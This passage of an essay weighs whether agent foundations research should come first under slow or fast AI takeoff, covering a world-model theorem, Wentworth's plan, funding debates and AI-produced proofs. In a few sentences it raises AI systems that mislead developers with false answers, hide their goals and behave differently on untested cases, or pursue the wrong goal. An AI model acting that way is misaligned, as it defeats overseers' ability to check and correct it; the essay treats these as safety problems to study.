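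The proof is a method for questioning the agent. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30 percent of the time, and a researcher who has never seen the door wants to know this. The researcher gives the agent the task of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first move. A good agent will bet on more than 10 openings if r is 10, and on at most 50 if r is 50. As the researcher raises r, the agent switches its bet at around 30, which reveals how often the door opens.

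By repeating this for every state and action, the researcher can reconstruct the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, P is 0.3. If the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 6.5 percentage points of the truth. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is within 0.65 points. Even if the agent does only half as well as possible on goals of that length, the estimate is within 0.92 points. So the theorem is not limited to perfect reasoners, which were Ngo's main worry. It also becomes more informative as tasks get longer, and safety researchers worry most about long tasks.

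Richens and colleagues proved that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. To choose the better of two doors, an agent needs to know which one is more likely to open, but not how likely either one is. They also tested a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error.

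*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds if the agent chooses partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. Above that, an agent facing two incompatible options could flip a coin every time and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the true state of the world, provided that the goals are about that state. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. Soares's diamond problem involved a similar gap between predicting observations and knowing what is in the world.

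These results are good evidence that exact statements about arbitrary capable agents are possible. They are also closer to real AI than Shah expected such theory to be, because they hold for any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its training.

But they don't provide the kind of prediction that Rice and Manheim described. The researcher has to find out what the agent would do in many situations, and learns about the environment from that. Demski wanted to know roughly what an agent would do before anyone built and ran it. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses its knowledge, or whether it uses that knowledge to plan.

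The theorem also leaves out goals, a more serious omission for safety. It assumes the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, but making an AI do that is a large part of the alignment problem. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would not have met this assumption. An agent that wanted to mislead its developers could also give false answers to the researcher's questions.

Richens and colleagues hope that people will use such methods to extract what a capable AI knows and then check its plans for danger. The methods will need to be much more efficient for that, because their experiment had only 20 possible states, and a room with just 30 light switches has about a billion.

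The theorem also bears on Garrabrant's premise that ordinary AI research is unlikely to produce most of the missing concepts. Richens and his coauthors proved it at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, and published it at a major machine learning conference. Agent foundations researchers had helped to clear up part of the subject. The paper cites Wentworth's discussion of an older theorem, which people had wrongly taken to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. One theorem is a small part of what Garrabrant had in mind, but if AI companies keep producing such results, a slow takeoff would give them time to produce more, which would weaken the case for a separate research program.

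## Whether the work keeps its priority if takeoff is slow

A slow takeoff gives everybody more time, including people who do other kinds of safety research. Whether agent foundations should still come first depends on what those people could do with that time. John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI and has defended its habit of assuming unlimited computing power, thinks they could do very little until researchers understand agents better.

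### A plan with a two-year trigger

In 2021 Wentworth published The Plan, his plan for AI alignment. The first step was to sort out fundamental confusions about agency, and the second was to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess was that general AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years.

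Wentworth believed that nearly all the available gains would come from becoming less confused, so timelines hardly affected his strategy. He would change it much only if they fell to about 18 to 24 months, the time he thought he would need to put together the best system he could from whatever people understood by then. He expected the job itself to take less than a year, and added a margin in case his plan was too optimistic and for a little trial and error.

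This rule doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff might object that engineers can make AI safe by trying things and keeping what works. Wentworth answered that this works only if they can recognize an improvement. A company can test every change to its website and still never make a profit if it measures the wrong thing, and nobody will reach the Moon by building gliders that fly farther and farther. Researchers can invent measures of alignment, but he didn't expect better scores on them to bring aligned AI much closer.

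If Wentworth is right, extra years of experiments are worth little, and foundations research comes first at any takeoff speed. Wentworth's view is the premise that Rice and Manheim called M, that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Wentworth gives a reason for M that doesn't involve takeoff speed, which Soares's 2018 update mostly didn't do.

The history of science gives his view only partial support. People who favor experiments cite DNA. In the 1940s, John von Neumann reasoned from first principles that living things must store hereditary information digitally, but he got no further, and researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the molecule's structure. People who favor theory reply that Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in a 1944 book that the molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal," regular enough to be stable and irregular enough to carry information.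 James Watson and Francis Crick both credited the book. So the experimenters had a useful but rough concept to guide them, and they didn't wait for a finished theory.

Wentworth also disputed how MIRI described itself. He thought its researchers had mostly asked how to build an AI with particular properties, such as goals that survive self-modification, and had treated understanding agents in general as secondary. He saw agents that copy themselves as an obvious starting point for a model of evolution, which researchers could then check against biology. He thought nobody who wanted such a model would have started with proof systems that prove things about other proof systems.

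Scott Garrabrant disagreed. He thought MIRI had been aiming at a general theory of agency all along, through two almost complete changes of staff, and that its papers made the work look more specific to AI than it was. If MIRI and Wentworth were pursuing nearly the same goal, MIRI's slow progress was evidence that Wentworth's would be slow too. Garrabrant suggested counting MIRI's time on its own research as half as much time on Wentworth's. He didn't think this hurt Wentworth's prospects much, because MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over the previous decade.

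### What changed by 2025

Wentworth expected that within about five years, or by around the end of 2026, researchers in the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having shared tools and a general roadmap. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on this. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent, and expected to do more of the work himself with his collaborator David Lorell.

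Their main subject is abstraction, meaning how a mind can describe a complicated thing with a few useful facts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* explains it with a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows, so an observer soon loses track of all of them. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful for prediction. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas. If much of the world is like this, AI systems will share many concepts with people, and developers could look for those concepts inside the systems.

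Wentworth and Lorell have developed a mathematical test for such concepts, which they call natural latents. Roughly, a natural latent is information that you can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what the parts have in common. For example, you can estimate the energy of the gas from almost any region of the box. Once you know the energy, you can't learn anything more about one region by measuring a distant one.

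In late 2023 and early 2024, they tried to apply the theory by building an image editor. It was meant to let a user adjust a natural latent inside an image-generating network and, say, move one person's head without changing anything else. After three or four months, it didn't work very well. They learned little from the failure about what was wrong, and came to regard the project as a major mistake. One hurried attempt is weak evidence against the theory, but in 2021 Wentworth had hoped to have algorithms ready for other engineers to apply by the middle of 2022.

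In the second step of later versions of the plan, developers would look through the concepts an AI already has, find one that makes a good goal, and redirect the AI's search toward it, instead of teaching it human values. A commenter on the 2025 update doubted that this would work for the concepts people care about most. The energy of a gas may be the same for every observer, but love and humor might depend on how human minds are built. The commenter also thought the theory was "probably basically useless" because it was meant to explain all concepts but was based on a handful of examples.

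Wentworth now expects that if time is short, people will have to hand some of the research to AI. He thinks human understanding will remain the bottleneck, because people will still need to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He and Lorell therefore plan to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game."

In 2021, a two-year deadline was a reason to stop doing theory and start building. By 2025, AI could do much of the building, and the reason to do theory was that people would need it to check the AI's work. The case for theory became less sensitive to timelines just as timelines were getting shorter, which is a little suspicious. But the new reason is testable, because it fails if people can judge AI's alignment research well enough with the concepts they already have.

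### Whether anybody would use the results

A more pessimistic argument about slow takeoff came out of a 2024 exchange. Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training program for AI safety researchers, had explained why he gave money to PIBBSS, an organization that supports safety research drawing on the study of intelligence in living things and societies. He did so partly because he thought such research would be valuable if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected.

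A commenter whom others called James was skeptical. He thought a slow takeoff would make alignment much easier, and that all the prominent methods relied heavily on one. Even if agent foundations researchers produced good results, he expected AI companies to ignore them and use methods that were many times easier. He thought those methods would probably be good enough if takeoff was slow, but that everyone would die if it was fast.

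James saw two ways he could be wrong about this. Researchers might find a way to detect a fast takeoff before it was too late, with evidence strong enough to make companies pause or drop their plans. Or foundations research might produce a method so good that companies preferred it even in a slow takeoff. He thought both were unlikely, though he added that work with a low chance of success can still be worth doing. He was also uncertain how fast takeoff would be, and complained that people had mostly stopped trying to find out.

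This argument challenges the research's usefulness as well as its priority. Someone could accept every premise of the deconfusion argument and still conclude that the research has no effect, because better concepts help only if the people building AI use them. The earlier history of learned optimizers suggests that developers pick up a simple idea when it describes their own systems. It would be much harder to persuade them to adopt a theory that required replacing those systems.

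Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than other questions, such as how long it will be until general AI exists and whether an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior did not. He agreed that a fast takeoff would make alignment much harder, but he wasn't sure which research would then be best. It might be an attempt at a provable solution that works the first time, or just the usual research done faster.

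He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. One is a long pause in AI progress, which would leave time to design a highly reliable agent. In the other, people build AI systems good enough to do alignment research, temporarily ban superintelligence, and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Human overseers who already understood the foundations could better judge the AIs' work.

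A takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave no time for either the pause or the moratorium. Kidd's reasons for funding the work are therefore strongest when events move slowly enough for people to stop and check, which reverses the usual connection between theory and fast takeoff.

James thought the second situation was the best argument he knew of for agent foundations. He was less impressed by the prospect of a long pause, since people could wait until they knew they had extra time before starting research that takes a long time to produce results. His objection is reasonable unless the insights have to come in sequence, in which case adding researchers later can't make up for the lost years.

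James also pointed out that the second argument depends on how far the AIs need to go beyond existing concepts. If they mostly need to do a great deal of routine work with those concepts, people with some training can supervise them. If they need to go much further, a few more years of human theory might not help overseers follow their work. Nobody knew which it would be, and he was hesitant to bet on either.

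### The same value in a different place

Foundations research can be equally valuable at any takeoff speed and still lose its priority if takeoff is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can pay for one research team. A foundations team adds 2 percentage points to the chance that advanced AI goes well, whether takeoff is fast or slow. An empirical team adds 1 point if takeoff is fast, because it has almost no time to study the relevant systems, and 6 points if takeoff is slow.

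Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected benefits are:

foundations: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2

empirical work: 1p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p

Foundations research comes first only if 2 is greater than 6 − 5p, which means p, the probability of a fast takeoff, has to be above 80 percent. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. At that probability, empirical work is worth about 4.3 points, while foundations research is still worth 2.

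People in this dispute would choose different numbers. The table keeps the example's fast-takeoff figures and varies the others, which are also invented.

| Assumption | Foundations: fast / slow | Empirical: fast / slow | Foundations come first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2 / 2 | 1 / 6 | p is above 80% |
| Companies mostly ignore theory in a slow takeoff, as James expected | 2 / 0.5 | 1 / 6 | p is above 85% |
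| Working with advanced systems also improves theory | 2 / 4 | 1 / 6 | p is above 67% |
| Extra time hardly helps experiments, as Wentworth argued | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | always |

James's objection changes the ranking little, because empirical work was already well ahead in a slow takeoff. The ranking depends much more on whether Wentworth is right about experiments. So the argument about priority is mainly about how much empirical work achieves when it has time, and someone can win it without proving anything about the value of theory.

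The example also assumes that there is only one team to fund. Suppose instead that there are three, that takeoff is certain to be slow, and that each additional empirical team adds half as much as the one before. The first empirical team then adds 6 points, the second 3 and the third 1.5, so the funder should assign two teams to experiments and one to foundations. Dewey reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when he supported a modest program because other people were neglecting the subject. Foundations research can therefore still deserve some funding if takeoff is slow, even when it is no longer the top priority.

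### How fast AI was improving in 2026

The best-known measure of AI's recent pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

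The analysis predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. Measurement is a further complication, since the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure," according to the title of another METR report.

The trend in time horizons gives some idea of what gradual progress could feel like, although time horizons don't measure takeoff and the tasks are mostly software. A year has about 250 working days, so going from day-long tasks to year-long ones takes eight doublings. That would take 29 months at the early 2026 rate, or 56 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

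Progress like this would count as slow, because it takes years and follows a steady trend. Developers would see a series of increasingly capable systems, as people who favor empirical work hope. But 29 months isn't long for research that began in 2013 and still has most of its original problems open. The choice between fast and slow takeoff leaves out this case, in which AI advances smoothly but faster than the theory.

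The early 2026 analysis gave a median of three years until general AI, or early 2029. On that forecast, researchers following Wentworth's original 2021 rule would switch from developing theory to applying it in early 2027.

Developers could also use a gradual takeoff to look inside their systems. They can already record every artificial neuron in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, so some people think developers lack only better software for analyzing the data.

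People who favor theory answer that neuroscientists have collected increasingly detailed data for a century and still understand very little about the brain. They argue that researchers need at least a rough theory to know which patterns matter, so a slow takeoff won't help much if it only gives them more data.

### When proofs become cheap

Most agent foundations output is mathematics, and AI became very good at it in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of these and proved special cases of another 27 percent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about one in eleven. The paper puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

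Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved in November.

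If agent foundations was once short of proofs, it no longer is. A researcher can now give a model a question about agents and their successors that would have taken months of work in 2013. This could shorten the time needed to develop the theory, which would weaken the argument for starting long before takeoff. It could also make a separate research program unnecessary, if an AI company can produce the theory in an afternoon once it wants to.

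A proof settles a question that someone has already stated. The hard part of logical induction was finding a criterion worth proving things about, and most of the properties people wanted then followed from it. Nobody has stated the diamond problem as precisely, so there is nothing yet for an AI to prove.

*Deconfusion*, a wiki entry from the agent foundations group Dovetail, describes the field's difficulty in much the same way. Its researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain properties, but are still too confused to define them. They expect practical applications to require more deconfusion first.

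In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes a related point about mathematics in general. He knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but he was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

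Faster proofs can still help researchers choose concepts, because trying to prove something with a definition often reveals that the definition is wrong. Suppose someone has 20 possible definitions of an optimizer and needs three months to check whether each one has the properties it should. Checking them all takes five years. If an AI can check each one in a day, it takes less than a month, and coming up with new definitions becomes the slow step.

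### A theorem for $135,000

One recent project shows how much AI can speed up the mathematics around a concept. Singular learning theory relates how a network learns to the shape of its loss landscape, a surface whose height shows how badly the network performs at each possible setting. Wentworth thinks this theory, or something like it, is probably necessary for understanding how networks come to represent the world. The theory relies on a deep theorem, the resolution of singularities, which lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one.

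The startup Resolution had AI agents turn the theorem into a form a computer can check. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher first worked with agents on two plans, one short enough for a person to follow and the other 112 pages long and broken into small steps. A coordinating agent then carried out the detailed plan with other agents. The work took about a week, cost about $135,000, and produced some 600,000 lines of code. The company has since used the result to extend parts of the theory.

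However, a commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that singular learning theory in its basic form describes the wrong kind of learning, because it treats learning as if training could search every possible parameter setting at once. Real training moves from one setting to a nearby one, so what the network can learn depends on the route. If 1,000 components must all be in place before any of them is useful, training has to find the whole arrangement by chance, which takes a number of steps exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn them in useful chunks of at most 50, the number of steps is exponential only in 50.

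The commenter regarded the basic theory as good preparation for a more realistic one, so the objection isn't a reason to discard it. But no number of checked theorems about the basic theory would answer the objection, because it concerns which theory applies, and at present a person has to decide that.

### Researchers on both sides

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on theory closer to machine learning than most agent foundations research. Its experience is the best evidence that proofs and concepts improve together. In 2026, one of its researchers described the agenda as a cycle in which progress on concrete technical problems had clarified the philosophical picture, which then led to more technical progress.

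The concrete problems involve estimating how a system behaves without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose you want the average score of every whole number up to about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. You check 1,000 numbers and find 540 that score +1 and 460 that score −1, for a total of 80. With ordinary sampling, you assume the rest resemble those 1,000 and estimate the average as 80/1,000, or 0.08. The alternative is to start with a reason to expect about as many +1s as −1s. You then keep the total of 80 from the numbers you checked and assume the others cancel out, which makes the average about 80 divided by a billion.

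This matters for safety because an AI that is hiding its goals will behave differently in the cases nobody has tested. People can also divide up the problem. ARC can ask different mathematicians to find such a method for different types of network, and presumably it could ask an AI too.

Other parts of the same agenda are far from that stage. ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic" but has no clear definition of the word. It would like to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this goal as a precise conjecture. It has also spent little time recently on what an AI should be aligned to. If proofs became easy to produce, some of this work would speed up immediately, but for the rest, someone would first have to work out what to prove.

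Agent foundations researchers disagree about how much of their subject is ready. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion, a mathematician reported that colleagues were anxious about their careers and that some were leaving for AI companies. Others asked whether these mathematicians could work on alignment instead. MIRI had once told mathematicians that alignment was really a mathematical problem, but it later shifted from this research to policy.

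Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, didn't think anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, people rarely keep a large open question in mind for years, make progress on it, and stay willing to replace their basic ideas. He estimated that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would still not come close to a solution. His suggestion that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence fits his view that people are scarce, rather than proofs.

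Another commenter thought many problems in embedded agency and decision theory were too poorly defined for mathematicians to attack. One example was reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so even listing the properties that a theory of this reasoning should have takes philosophical progress. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed.

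On the other side, a commenter who had promoted mathematical approaches to safety for several years said mathematicians already had plenty to do, and mentioned Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda and Resolution. Another mathematician had just released a collection of open problems in eight areas of AI safety. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them, which suggests that AI can help pose questions too. It is harder to say whether they are the right questions, and having many of them doesn't show that they are.

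The question of who chooses the direction also comes up in experimental safety research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments first, because an agent can design and run them once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research involves deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He classes designing tests and benchmarks as conceptual, although experimenters currently do most of it and often find it the hardest part.

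If he is right, automation changes the invented example. In a slow takeoff, AI agents could run the experiments that made the first empirical teams so valuable. One more human team might then add only 1 point by doing experiments but 2 by working on foundations, so foundations would come first for people even in a slow takeoff. That advantage would last only until AI could also choose good concepts. Human theorists would then be useful mainly for checking its choices, which is the job Kidd had in mind for them.
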